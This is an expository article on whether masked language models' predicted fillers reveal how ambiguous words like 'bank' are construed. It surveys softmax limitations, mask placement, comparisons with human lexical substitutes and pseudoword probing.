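# Masked-word prediction as evidence of how ambiguous words are understood

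## How masked-word prediction works and what is inferred from it

A masked language model is a neural network trained to guess hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) built at Google as a general base for language tasks such as answering questions. It is tiny by 2026 standards. Jurafsky and Martin (2026, *Masked Language Models*) put it at about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 405 billion for Llama 3. RoBERTa has the same architecture but is better trained. The other main family is next-word models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, which guess each word from the preceding text only.

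BERT was trained to predict hidden words so that it would develop useful internal representations. Researchers have since used such predictions as evidence, because the words a model predicts seem to show how it interprets the rest of the sentence. If its top prediction for "He waited at the bank for the ____" is "boat", it has presumably interpreted "bank" as a riverside; if the top prediction is "teller", it has presumably interpreted "bank" as a place that handles money. The method needs few resources and its output is easy to read, but it combines several steps that can fail separately.

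### How BERT learns to fill a gap

Training needs only text. BERT was trained on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, using a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It then picks 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. Of these, it replaces 80% with a mask symbol, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a random replacement, "lunch was delicious" may become "lunch was gasp". The random and unchanged tokens are included because the mask symbol never appears in ordinary text, so a model that had learned to predict only at masks would be poorly suited to its later uses.

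At each chosen position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the original token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Using natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Only the original token counts as correct, so if the author wrote "ferry", "boat" counts as wrong however well it fits the context.

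The probabilities come from scores. For each position the network computes a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller standard version of BERT. Such a list is a contextual embedding: it represents a word as used in one particular sentence, so "bank" gets a different list in each new context. The output layer compares the list at the masked position, call it h, with a fixed list e for each vocabulary entry w, and adds a constant b for that entry:

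score(w) = h · e(w) + b(w)

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp(score(w)) / sum of exp(score(v)) over all entries v

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. If a vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The words a model predicts for a position, with their probabilities, are called fillers. The ratio between two fillers' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, and a two-point difference always gives odds of about 7.4 to 1. Since the total is fixed, a higher probability for one filler leaves less for the others. "Boat", "ferry" and "ship" share whatever probability the context gives to vessels, so a low probability for one of them may mean only that it has many synonyms.

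Softmax has a less obvious weakness that matters for ambiguous words in particular, because they tend to produce contexts that leave two unlike things open. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, used a sentence about a jester who wonders whether to bow first to the woman or to the king, and then decides on the ____. The two good fillers are "woman" and "king". But a single list h has to lie close to the fixed lists of both, and the midpoint between "woman" and "king" is also roughly the midpoint between "queen" and "man". GPT-2 may therefore rank "queen" above "woman", though the sentence mentions no queen. Chang and McCallum proved that whenever the fixed lists of a few words are linearly dependent, however long the lists are, there is some combination of those words that softmax cannot rank above the others.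 Their proof leaves out the constant b, which BERT has, and their remedy helped BERT less than it helped GPT-2.

### Homonyms, polysemes and construal

"Bank" is a homonym, a word form with unrelated meanings (the side of a river and a business that keeps money). "School" is a polyseme, a word with several related senses, including a building (the school has a new roof) and an institution (the school has changed its policy). *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) states that polysemy is much more common than homonymy and cites psycholinguistic evidence that people process the two very differently. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) places them on a continuum and expresses doubt that any criterion can separate them consistently. Jurafsky and Martin use "polysemy" more broadly, for any ambiguity of sense, so they call "bank" polysemous.

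Construal is the way someone understands a word or an entity in a given context. It includes choosing between two senses of "bank", but also, for instance, judging whether a thing counts as living. Trott, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP*, illustrate it with a parent's account of a newborn who brings "regime change", squawks, and runs on "sleep-input-output cycles". The parent describes the child in turn as a tyrant, a bird and a machine, without changing the dictionary sense of "baby". For Trott and colleagues, speakers construe when they choose how to present something, and hearers construe when they reconstruct what the speaker meant.

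### Where the mask goes

A researcher studying an ambiguous word can put the mask in one of three places, and the model has to predict something different in each case.

One option is to mask the ambiguous word itself. Given "He waited at the ____ for the teller", a model might predict "counter" or "window" alongside "bank". Because "bank" is hidden, the model cannot interpret it, and the predictions show at most what sort of thing would fit there. This can be well suited to testing whether a text treats some entity as a person or as a tool, because that question is about the surrounding text.

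A researcher can also leave the ambiguous word visible and mask a nearby word, as in "The ____ at the bank was slow". Predicting "current" would suggest the river sense of "bank", and predicting "service" would suggest the financial sense. But the rest of the sentence also affects the prediction, so separating the effect of "bank" from that of "slow" requires a comparison, such as replacing "bank" with an unambiguous word.

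The last option is to put the mask at the end, which makes a masked model imitate a next-word model. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, did this in order to give BERT sentences from psycholinguistic experiments, where people had supplied the final word. The imitation is imperfect even if the model is flawless, as a little probability theory makes plain. The end of the sentence is itself context to the right of the mask, so an ideal masked model would return the next-word distribution reweighted by how well each word can come last:

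P(w | left context, then the end) is proportional to P(w | left context) × P(the end | left context, w)

After "He waited at the bank for the", words like "first" and "old" are plausible next words. But sentences rarely end right after them, so when the blank is the last word of the sentence, the masked model gives them very little probability, while "boat" remains likely.

The same factor explains why leaving out the full stop changes BERT's predictions. *Using a Bert model to get the predictability of words*, a tutorial for the R package pangoling, runs BERT on "The apple doesn't fall far from the ____" with and without a full stop after the gap. Without one, BERT gives the full stop itself a probability of about 0.94 and "tree" less than 0.0002. Adding the full stop raises the probability of "tree" about 3,000-fold to 0.50, ahead of "ground" at 0.14 and "sky" at 0.12. Texts in the training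 data seldom end without punctuation, so when the gap is the last token, a punctuation mark is the right answer. Ettinger adds a full stop after every mask for a related reason, to make BERT predict a single word rather than the beginning of a phrase.

Masking everything to the right of the target word creates a new problem, because BERT predicts each masked token as if it were independent of the others. If a two-word gap could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", nothing in the calculation rules out "New Angeles". Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, measured the effect on pairs of adjacent masked tokens. They used perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, which can be read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. On one set of sentences, the smaller BERT's perplexity per token was 74.7 under the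 independence assumption and 21.6 with a joint distribution fitted to its one-mask predictions. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, left masking everything to the right out of their main comparison because it also makes BERT generate poor text.

A masked model's probabilities can also contradict one another. A next-word model's probabilities always multiply out to one consistent distribution over whole texts, but a masked model can produce far more conditional probabilities than such a distribution needs, and nothing forces them to agree. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, tested this on sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", in the same sentence. Eight conditional probabilities link the four pairs, and any seven determine the eighth. Over 7,431 such sets,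 the value RoBERTa gave differed from the value implied by its other seven by an average of about 0.8 in natural logarithms, a factor of more than two. A difference of that size between two fillers is therefore weak evidence if the two probabilities come from different mask patterns. Comparisons are safer when the pattern stays the same and only the wording changes.

BERT cannot fill a single mask with a word that is missing from its vocabulary. It splits "souvenir", for example, into three pieces, "so", "uven" and "ir". Lists of fillers therefore leave out rarer words with no sign that they are missing, and a sense that typically appears with rare words will look weaker than it is. Ettinger used only items whose expected word was a single BERT token, which reduced one set from 40 items to 34.

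Researchers can score a word of their choosing that the model splits into pieces, but the score can be misleading. The older method masks one piece at a time and leaves the others visible. The piece "so" is easy to guess from "uven" and "ir", so "souvenir" is scored as highly predictable in "The traveler lost the souvenir", even though nothing earlier in the sentence suggests it. Kauf and Ivanova instead mask each piece together with all later pieces of the same word. In their main test set, where BERT splits about a fifth of the words, the older method even tended to rate longer sentences as more probable than shorter ones, and the correction removed this tendency. The choice of method mattered less on closely matched sentence pairs, where it changed accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points across four models.

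### Three inferences

When a researcher goes from a list of fillers to a statement about how people understand a word, the argument rests on three premises.

1. The fillers to which the model gives high probability are words that the context makes likely.
2. If the model gives those fillers high probability, it has construed the ambiguous word or entity in the way they suggest.
3. People who read the same words construe them as the model does.

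Here, a "model's construal" means only an internal state that distinguishes one reading of an ambiguous word from another and affects what the model predicts. The premises are independent enough that each needs its own evidence.

The ideal way to test a model's probabilities is to compare them with the true ones, which nobody has for English. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, therefore made a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They derived a grammar with 2.5 million weighted rules from half a million sentences of books, generated 7.5 million sentences from it, and trained small models on the result. The log-probabilities of the masked, BERT-type model accounted for 92.7% of the variation in the true ones, and those of the GPT-2-type model for 97.0%. The masked model was further from its optimum even though its task was easier. On this material, a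 perfect predictor that sees both sides of the gap has a perplexity of 63.9, against 183.1 for one that sees only the left.

The experiment supports the first premise well for masked prediction in general, but less well for the part that matters most for ambiguous words. The grammar preserves sentence structure better than it preserves which words tend to occur together, for example that dogs bark more often than cats do. Those associations distinguish the riverside sense of "bank" from the business sense.

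For real English, researchers usually substitute cloze probability for true probabilities. Cloze probability is the share of people who supply a given word when asked to complete a sentence. Ettinger treats it as the best available standard for human prediction, but warns that it is not a true probability over a vocabulary and can be compared only loosely with a model's softmax values. Cloze probabilities and softmax values do differ measurably.

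### Why fillers do not fix a sense

The second premise is weaker than it looks, and arithmetic alone is enough to show it. Whatever the model, the probability of a filler after an ambiguous word is a sum over the senses of that word:

P(word | context) = sum over senses of P(sense | context) × P(word | sense, context)

Take "He waited at the bank for the ____" again, with invented numbers. Under the river sense "boat" has a probability of 0.4, and under the money sense 0. "Teller" has 0 under the river sense and 0.1 under the money sense. Let the two senses be equally likely. Then

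P(boat) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20

P(teller) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

In this invented example, the two senses of "bank" are equally likely, but "boat" is four times as likely as "teller", so anyone judging by the fillers alone would conclude that the bank is a riverside. The difference comes entirely from the second factor. People at a riverside wait mostly for boats, whereas people in a financial bank may wait for a teller, a manager, a loan or a receipt.

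Other settings make the problem worse. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| P(river sense) | P(money sense) | P(boat), given river | P(teller), given money | P(boat) | P(teller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Filler probabilities alone do not determine the probability of a sense. The first two rows have the same filler probabilities, 0.20 and 0.05, even though the odds between the senses differ. In the third row, the money sense is more than twice as likely as the river sense, yet "boat" is still the more likely filler.

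The fillers' probabilities limit how probable each sense can be. A filler that occurs under only one sense cannot be more probable than that sense, so if "boat" has a probability of 0.20, the river sense has at least 0.20, and if "teller" has 0.05, the money sense has at least 0.05. The river sense is therefore between 0.20 and 0.95. Adding up the probabilities of many fillers that belong to one sense narrows the range, but a word like "rain" fits both senses and doesn't narrow it.

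Changes in the odds between two words are more informative than the odds themselves. If a researcher rewords the sentence and the odds of "boat" to "teller" fall from 4 to 1 (first row) to 12 to 7 (third row), the odds between the senses have fallen by the same factor, provided that the probability of each word given each sense has not changed. This assumption can fail. For example, mentioning a storm earlier in the sentence would change what people wait for at a riverside as well as how likely the riverside sense is.

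Evidence for the second premise therefore has to identify the sense without relying on the relative probabilities of two fillers. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, found a way to do this for next-word models. They gave GPT-2 openings such as "The employees understood the contract", where "the contract" may be the object of "understood" or the subject of a new clause ("the contract would be changed"). For each opening, they sampled 100 complete continuations, used a parser to sort them by reading, and took each reading's share as its probability. On average, 27% of GPT-2's continuations took the new-clause reading. Nearly all did when the opening contained "that" before "the contract", which rules out the other reading.

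A whole continuation usually shows which reading it belongs to, but a single word often doesn't. Aina and Linzen also compared the share of continuations that fit each reading with a single-word measure, the extra surprisal of "would" when "that" is missing. The two measures were strongly related in GPT-2 (a rank correlation of −0.70) but far from interchangeable. Aina and Linzen studied grammatical ambiguities. Applying their method to a word like "bank" would require many continuations and a reliable way to sort them into riversides and businesses, and BERT is a bad candidate for supplying the continuations because it is poor at writing text.

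A second method uses contextual embeddings. In the standard procedure, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, one averages the embeddings of "bank" over sentences that people have labelled with the river sense, does the same for the money sense, and checks which average is closer to the embedding of "bank" in a new sentence. If this method and the fillers indicate the same sense across many sentences, that supports the second premise, but only to the extent that the model uses the difference between the embeddings when it predicts.

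Shuffling words also helps test whether a model needed to read the sentence to predict the correct filler. One of Ettinger's tests uses two-sentence items. In one item, a man catches a pass and scores a touchdown, and the last word, after "a good game of", should be "football". When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, the share of items on which the larger BERT's top guess was right fell from 35.3% to 17.4%. Word order therefore mattered, but many of the items the model still got right contained a strongly related word such as "touchdown", so it could have reached the correct filler by association.

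The third premise requires human data on the same sentences, which can be completions, judgements of which sense a word has, or measurements taken while people read. These kinds of data can disagree. Ettinger's materials come from experiments in which the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, diverged from the cloze probabilities for the same material, because people with time to think used information not yet reflected in the fast response. A model could therefore match one measure without matching the other. Cloze completions come from readers, so a claim about what a writer meant by "bank" needs some further reason to think that those readers understood the word as the writer did.

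## Model fillers compared with the substitutes people give for a word

Cloze completions are the nearest human equivalent of model fillers, because people who complete a sentence have not seen the missing word either. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares such completions with model probabilities. To learn how people understand a word they have seen, researchers instead use lexical substitution, in which a person reads a sentence containing the word and offers other words that could replace it. For example, someone who offers "shore" for "bank" has understood it as land beside water.

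Most of the work below relies on CoInCo (Concepts in Context), a collection of substitutes people gave for words in context. To build it, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014, *What Substitutes Tell Us*) took 2,474 sentences of news and fiction and had online workers replace nearly every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, 15,629 in all. Six workers saw each word highlighted, along with the sentences before and after, and each gave up to five substitutes that "would not change the meaning". They produced 167,336 responses, about 11 per word.

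These substitutes track senses, though loosely. Kremer and colleagues matched the sets of substitutes for nouns and verbs to senses in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Each set had about six words. Two sets for the same noun shared 2.2 words on average when the noun had the same sense, and only 0.4 when the senses differed. Substitutes also vary within a sense. For "charge", meaning a person in someone's care, people gave "protégé" in one sentence and "underling" in another. The lists that two workers gave for the same word overlapped by only 19% on average.

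### Combining expectation with word meaning

In *Modeling word interpretation with deep language models*, Aina, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) used CoInCo to test an account of interpretation that combines lexical information with expectation. Lexical information is whatever a word brings to every context, and expectation is what a listener would predict at that position before hearing the word. They took both from the same language model.

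Both appear in the output formula given earlier, score(w) = h · e(w) + b(w). The list h, computed with the word masked, stands for the expectation. The fixed list e(v) for the masked word v stands for the lexical information. The models in the study use the same fixed lists to read words and to predict them, so h and e(v) lie in the same space and can be mixed. Aina and colleagues scaled both to length one and tried two ways of mixing them into an interpretation i. The first is a weighted average:

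i = (1 − α) h + α e(v)

With α at 0 the interpretation is pure expectation, and with α at 1 it is the word's general meaning. The other method, the delta rule, starts from the expectation and moves it towards the word that actually occurred:

i = h − α ∇D, where D = 1 − cos(h, e(v))

Here cos is the cosine, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, and ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to h, the direction in which the distance grows fastest. The methods are more alike than they look. For lists of length one, working out the gradient gives

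i = (1 − αc) h + α e(v), where c = cos(h, e(v))

so both methods add some of the word to some of the expectation, and differ only in how much of the expectation they keep. That helps explain why they score almost the same.

The two models were the larger BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. Both used the text on either side of the gap. Aina and colleagues chose α on about 10,000 CoInCo items and tested on about 5,000 others, leaving out words missing from the models' vocabularies. In each case they ranked words by the cosine between i and the word's fixed list.

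The two measures both run from 0 to 1 and give more weight to substitutes that more people offered. For the ranking measure, generalised average precision (GAP), the candidates are all the substitutes that anyone gave for the word anywhere in CoInCo, and the model has to rank those given for this sentence at the top. For "charge", that means separating "protégé" from "accusation". The retrieval measure, recall at 10, is based on how many of the human substitutes are among the ten closest words in the whole vocabulary.

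| Model and measure | Expectation alone | Word embedding alone | Weighted average | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ranking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BERT, retrieval | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, ranking | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| LSTM, retrieval | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Combining BERT's expectation with the embedding always worked better than using either alone. In ranking, BERT's expectation alone beat the embedding and came close to the combination, but in retrieval it fell well behind both. This is probably because the ranking task provides the candidates. A list of everything people have offered for "charge" already contains the information that the word was "charge", so the model only has to use the context to choose from it.

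BERT's own predictions show the same dependence in *Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 1,132 words in context with rated substitutes. Its main score, out of 100, combines the accuracy and coverage of a model's ten best proposals. When Lee and colleagues ignored proposals outside their own candidate list, which came from CoInCo and a thesaurus, masking the word lowered BERT's score only from 31.7 to 30.9. When they counted every proposal, masking lowered it from 15.7 to 10.7. So a researcher who compares a few hand-picked fillers at a masked position may get sensible results largely because the fillers themselves supply information that the mask removed.

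The best single value of α for the weighted average was 0.3 for BERT and 0.5 for the LSTM, which is worse at predicting words. Aina and colleagues suspect that better models would need less of the word's embedding but would always need some of it. Letting α vary from item to item gave much higher scores than any single value, though part of that gain is automatic because they chose each item's α by looking at the human answers. Their LSTM examples show how the best balance can vary. For "guy" in a sentence about a "team guy" at a club, expectation alone produced "player" and "man", which people had also offered. For "beach" in a sentence about somebody driving a Jeep to the beach, the best setting gave the context no weight and produced "shore" and "coast".

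The study is indirect evidence of how BERT construes a word. The researchers computed the interpretation i outside the network, and it has no effect on what BERT predicts. The scores show that the two ingredients together contain much of what people's substitutes express, but not that BERT combines them in this way when it processes the word.

The embedding is also a poor guide to some ambiguous words, because it is the same for every sense of a word. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, give the example of "can" in "garbage can". People offered "bin", "disposal" and "container" as substitutes, and all three were among the top ten words from XLNet, a relative of BERT that in this set-up had access to the word. When Arefyev and colleagues added the word's general embedding, "could", "will" and "cannot" moved into the list, because "can" is usually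 a verb. Over whole datasets, however, adding the embedding helped a great deal. For context2vec, an older model that predicts from context alone, the share of CoInCo items on which the top guess matched a human substitute rose from 8% to 30%.

### When the masked word is not the expected one

Expectation and interpretation differ most visibly when the writer has used a word that is hard to predict from the context. *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) discusses a sentence in which a wine sent as a birthday gift "is too strong to drink". With "strong" masked, BERT's leading fillers are "hot", "thick" and "sweet", which are all possible complaints about a wine but do not mean "strong".

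A better model would not solve this, because the masked sentence would have been the same if the writer had complained that the wine was too sweet. The fillers would have been the same too, since nothing computed from that input can depend on which of the two words the writer used. Fillers produced with the word masked therefore cannot support the second inference, from fillers to the model's construal.

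Zhou and colleagues report that when the word is left in place, BERT gives it about 99.99% of the probability, which makes the order of the remaining words unreliable. This high probability results from BERT's training, which leaves as many of the words to be predicted unchanged as it replaces with random draws from about 30,000 tokens. If the context alone gives "strong" a probability of 0.3, the odds that a visible "strong" is the original are 0.3 to 1/30,000, or 9,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.99%. In the remaining cases "strong" got there by chance and carries no information about the original word, so an ideal predictor would divide the last 0.01% exactly as if the word were masked, with "hot", "thick" and "sweet" again the most probable.

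Unlike that ideal predictor, BERT still reflects the word in its next choices, if clumsily. With "strong" visible, they are "stronger", "strongly", "hard" and "much". This is a side effect of how the network represents similar words, and its training objective gives no reason to rely on it. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues blurred the word by setting a random 30% of the numbers in its embedding to zero. BERT then proposed "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard".

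Aina and colleagues' weighted average would handle the wine in a similar way. Up to a factor that is the same for every candidate w, its score is

(1 − α) cos(h, e(w)) + α cos(e(v), e(w))

The first term measures how well the candidate fits the context, and the second measures how much it resembles the original word in general. Three candidates to replace "strong" might score as follows, using invented cosines.

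| Candidate | Fit to context | Similarity to "strong" | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| potent | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| muscular | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The model replaces "strong" with "potent" only when its expectation from the sentence is combined with the word's embedding. Expectation alone gives "sweet", which fits the sentence but changes its meaning, and the embedding alone gives "muscular", which suits a different use of "strong".

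### How much information the mask removes

Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, measured how much masking worsens predictions on a different task. The task was to estimate how texts portray people on three scales: power, sentiment (good or bad) and agency (active or passive). For training, they used a lexicon of more than 20,000 English words that people had rated on these scales. They averaged BERT's contextual embeddings for each word across its occurrences in 42,306 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, then trained a regression to predict the ratings from these averages. They did this once with the word visible and once with it masked, and tested both versions on 2,000 new words.

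| BERT embeddings | Power | Sentiment | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word visible | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Word masked | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The figures are correlations with the human ratings. Squaring them gives the share of variation that the embeddings account for. Masking reduces this share by about a third for power, from 62% to 41%, and the drop is similar for the other two scales. Correlations fell further with a second method, which used only pairs of similar words with opposite ratings, from 0.65–0.71 to 0.41–0.47.

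Neither number measures how much masking a word hurts performance in a single sentence. Averaging over many occurrences favours the masked version, because a word's contexts together give much more information about it than any one of them does. But the ratings describe words out of context, so knowing which word it is helps more here than it would in a test of how one sentence uses the word.

Field and Tsvetkov point out that the visible word can also mislead. BERT may rate "king" as powerful because kings were powerful in its training data, whatever the text at hand says about this king. They tested this on news articles about sexual harassment allegations against the comedian Aziz Ansari, part of the #MeToo coverage, in which men who usually have power often appear without it. The task was to say which of two people or institutions the articles portrayed as more powerful. Over 383 pairs,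 masking raised accuracy from 42% to 50% with the regression and from 49% to 59% with the word-pair method. Accuracy was still low, since guessing would get 50% and counting mentions got 58%.

### Prediction as guessing the meaning of an unknown word

Misra and Rayz (2020), in *An Approximate Perspective on Word Prediction in Context*, suggest that predicting a masked word from its context amounts to inferring the meaning of an unknown word. They use Ontological Semantics, which represents meaning through a hand-built network of concepts. Each event in the network has slots, such as agent, theme and instrument, with graded conditions on what can fill them. For example, the agent of ingesting is an animal, and the theme is normally food or drink. The theme can also be a plant or another animal, but not a human.

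The idea goes back to an experiment by Taylor, Raskin and Hempelmann (2011), in *Towards Computational Guessing of Unknown Word Meanings*. They replaced the direct objects of 100 verbs with the invented word "zzz" and had a program infer what it might mean. The program could infer from "She decided she would rethink zzz before buying them for the whole house" that zzz is something one can think about, buy and put in a house. That description fits the original word, "curtains", but also fits furniture, wall paint and china. Taylor and colleagues judged 34.4% of the program's guesses unacceptable, and many of the acceptable ones were still far from the original meaning. In a sentence about a barking dog that infuriated the neighbours, the program's first guess for the neighbours was a wide receiver, a position in American football.

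Misra and Rayz applied the idea to BERT with the sentence "She quickly got dressed and brushed her ____". BERT gave "teeth" a probability of 0.89 and "hair" 0.11. Adding "with a comb" changed these to 0.11 for "teeth" and 0.87 for "hair", and adding "with a toothbrush" raised "teeth" to 0.99. The instrument therefore changed the prediction in the direction the theory requires. But in the comb sentence "ponytail" stayed below 0.0001, although a ponytail is hair. Misra and Rayz conclude that BERT may be good at predicting the default filler of a slot and bad at recognising the other things that could fill it. The low figure for "ponytail" is weak evidence of this, because probabilities also reflect how often people use a word, and people usually write "hair". The 0.11 for "teeth" is harder to explain this way, because people don't comb their teeth.

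The proposal is right when context is the reader's only source of information about the word. When a person sees "zzz" for the first time, their interpretation is the same as their expectation, so α is 0 in Aina and colleagues' terms. This doesn't apply to an invented word that a researcher has already tied to one sense of a real word, because it already has a meaning. The proposal is also nearly right for familiar words when the context allows only one real option, as in the toothbrush example.

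Ambiguous words like "bank" rarely meet either condition. The reader knows the word and needs the context only to choose between a few senses, which takes far less information than predicting the word from scratch. If "bank" is masked in "The bank was muddy", good fillers would include "road", "field" and "water", none of which means a riverside. But a reader who sees "bank" can tell from "muddy" that it means a riverside. A model's fillers can therefore be poor substitutes for a word even when its meaning is clear to a reader.

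### Newer models and the quality of human substitutes

A comparison between model fillers and human substitutes depends on the quality of the substitutes. Lee and colleagues asked people whether they would consider using each of CoInCo's substitutes if they were the author. They found that 75.7% of the substitutes failed to get approval from more than half of the judges, and 28.1% got none. CoInCo also misses good substitutes, since 42.5% of the acceptable ones in *Swords* came only from a thesaurus. People asked to think of substitutes give the words that come to mind, which are not always the ones they would approve.

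On *Swords*, GPT-3, a next-word model from 2020, scored 34.6 when unlisted proposals were ignored, compared with 34.1 for CoInCo's human answers and 48.8 for a separate group of human judges. GPT-3 therefore did about as well as people who named substitutes as they came to mind, but much worse than people who had time to weigh a list. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) argues that where human annotations are subjective and incomplete, a mismatch between model and annotator does not count as an error.

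More recent work has mostly stopped hiding the word. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, gave RoBERTa the original sentence followed by a copy with the word masked, so that the model had the word available but still had a gap to fill. Its top guess matched a human substitute for 34.7% of CoInCo items, against 23.5% for their own version of Zhou and colleagues' blurring method. (Zhou and colleagues had reported 56.3% for the full method, which neither Vladika and colleagues nor Arefyev and colleagues could reproduce.)

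Vladika et al. also asked 21 colleagues to choose between substitutes from CoInCo and from the two methods. When respondents could see the original word, they chose RoBERTa's suggestion in 62% of answers and CoInCo's in 25%. When the word was hidden, they chose RoBERTa's in 38% and CoInCo's in 41%. Each condition used a different set of 15 sentences, so the shift may come from the sentences rather than from a difference between expectation and interpretation.

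Current large models can follow instructions to list substitutes. The pipeline in *Conceptizer* (2026) marks the word in its sentence and asks two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to list words that could replace it "with the same meaning". A third model then filters the lists. The first two models do the same task as CoInCo's workers, so their answers concern the interpretation of the word, unlike fillers at a mask. However, a model's answer to a question about a word does not directly show the state it was in while processing the sentence.

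Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried to connect the two. To a small next-word model they added a component that splits each word's contribution into several vectors, intended to match senses roughly. In 5,161 CoInCo cases, they then gave the model a prompt that named a word and asked for a substitute, and strengthened one of that word's vectors by 20%. The total probability of the human substitutes rose in 89.8% of cases, compared with 50.6% when they picked the vector at random. This shows that an internal difference between readings of the word affects which substitutes the model predicts, as the second inference requires. However, the probability rose by only about 0.1% on average. Cruz and Aji also picked the vector by its effect on the model's own top predictions, so the success may be partly because those predictions already resembled the human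 answers.

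## Carrying one sense of a word into a new sentence

When a researcher masks an ambiguous word, the model never reads that word. Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, avoid this problem with a method called Masked Pseudoword Probing. They replace the ambiguous word with an artificial input vector, or pseudoword, that represents the word's meaning in one particular sentence. Then they mask a different word and check whether the model's predictions for it fit that meaning.

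### Learning a pseudoword

Take "The event is in London". The ambiguous word is "in", which can introduce a place or a time, and "London" settles which. BERT reads "in" as its fixed list, e(in), and its layers turn this into a contextual embedding x. Karidi and colleagues search for another input list z that leads to the same x:

z* = the z that minimises ‖BERT(z) − x‖²

Here BERT(z) is the contextual embedding when z replaces e(in) and the other words stay the same. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. BERT's parameters stay fixed, so the search adjusts only the numbers in z. The search runs from five random starting points, and Karidi and colleagues keep the result with the smallest difference.

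They then mask "London", replace "in" with z*, and look at the fillers for "The event is in ____". Cities would indicate the place sense, and months would indicate the time sense.

Karidi and colleagues point out that the ordinary list e(in) already meets the objective perfectly, because BERT computed x from that list. The formula therefore doesn't favour a list specific to the place sense, and a search that began at e(in) would stop there at once. From random starting points, the search ended at other lists, which behave differently from e(in) once "London" is removed. A likely reason is that BERT's layers add to their input rather than replace it, so copying part of x into z is an easy way to get close to x, and x already contains information from "London".

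### Results in the original sentence

The main test uses 94 short sentences and eight ambiguous words: the verbs "had", "started" and "run", and the prepositions "in", "for", "with", "about" and "on". Each word appears in two to four senses, usually with five sentences per sense. "Had", for example, may come before a food, an illness, a social event or a past participle, as in "I had slept". Karidi and colleagues chose verbs and prepositions because the word that follows often determines their sense. A linguist reviewed the sentences to make them natural and unambiguous.

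Karidi and colleagues judged by hand whether each of the top five fillers fitted the original sense. Where "on" indicated location in "The dinner is on the ____", they accepted "table" and "beach" but rejected "menu". The table compares the pseudoword with the ordinary word in the same masked sentence.

| Measure | Ordinary word | Pseudoword |
|---|---|---|
| Top filler fits the sense | 39.8% | 77.6% |
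| Top filler fits, verbs only | 36.4% | 83.7% |
| Top filler fits, prepositions only | 41.0% | 72.5% |
| Share of top five fillers that fit | 36.0% | 65.1% |
| Top filler is the hidden word itself | 5.3% | 24.5% |
| Hidden word is among the top 20 | 35.1% | 74.5% |

BERT's top predictions for the blank in "The dinner is on ____" were "fire", "offer" and "sale". When "on" was replaced with a pseudoword learned from "The dinner is on Monday", the top five predictions were all days of the week.

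The sentence and the position of the mask are the same in both columns, so any difference in the fillers must come from the list at the ambiguous word. The word that settled the sense is now hidden, so the pseudoword must contain information about it from the complete sentence, but it is hard to tell how much of that information is the sense of "in" and how much is the word "London" itself.

### Traces of the first sentence

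Karidi and colleagues note that BERT's top filler is usually not the hidden word, and conclude that the pseudoword has not just memorised it. That rules out the crudest form of copying, but the pseudoword roughly doubled the rate of fitting top fillers while making exact matches more than four times as common. As a result, the hidden word's share of fitting top fillers rose from about 13% with the ordinary word to 32% with the pseudoword.

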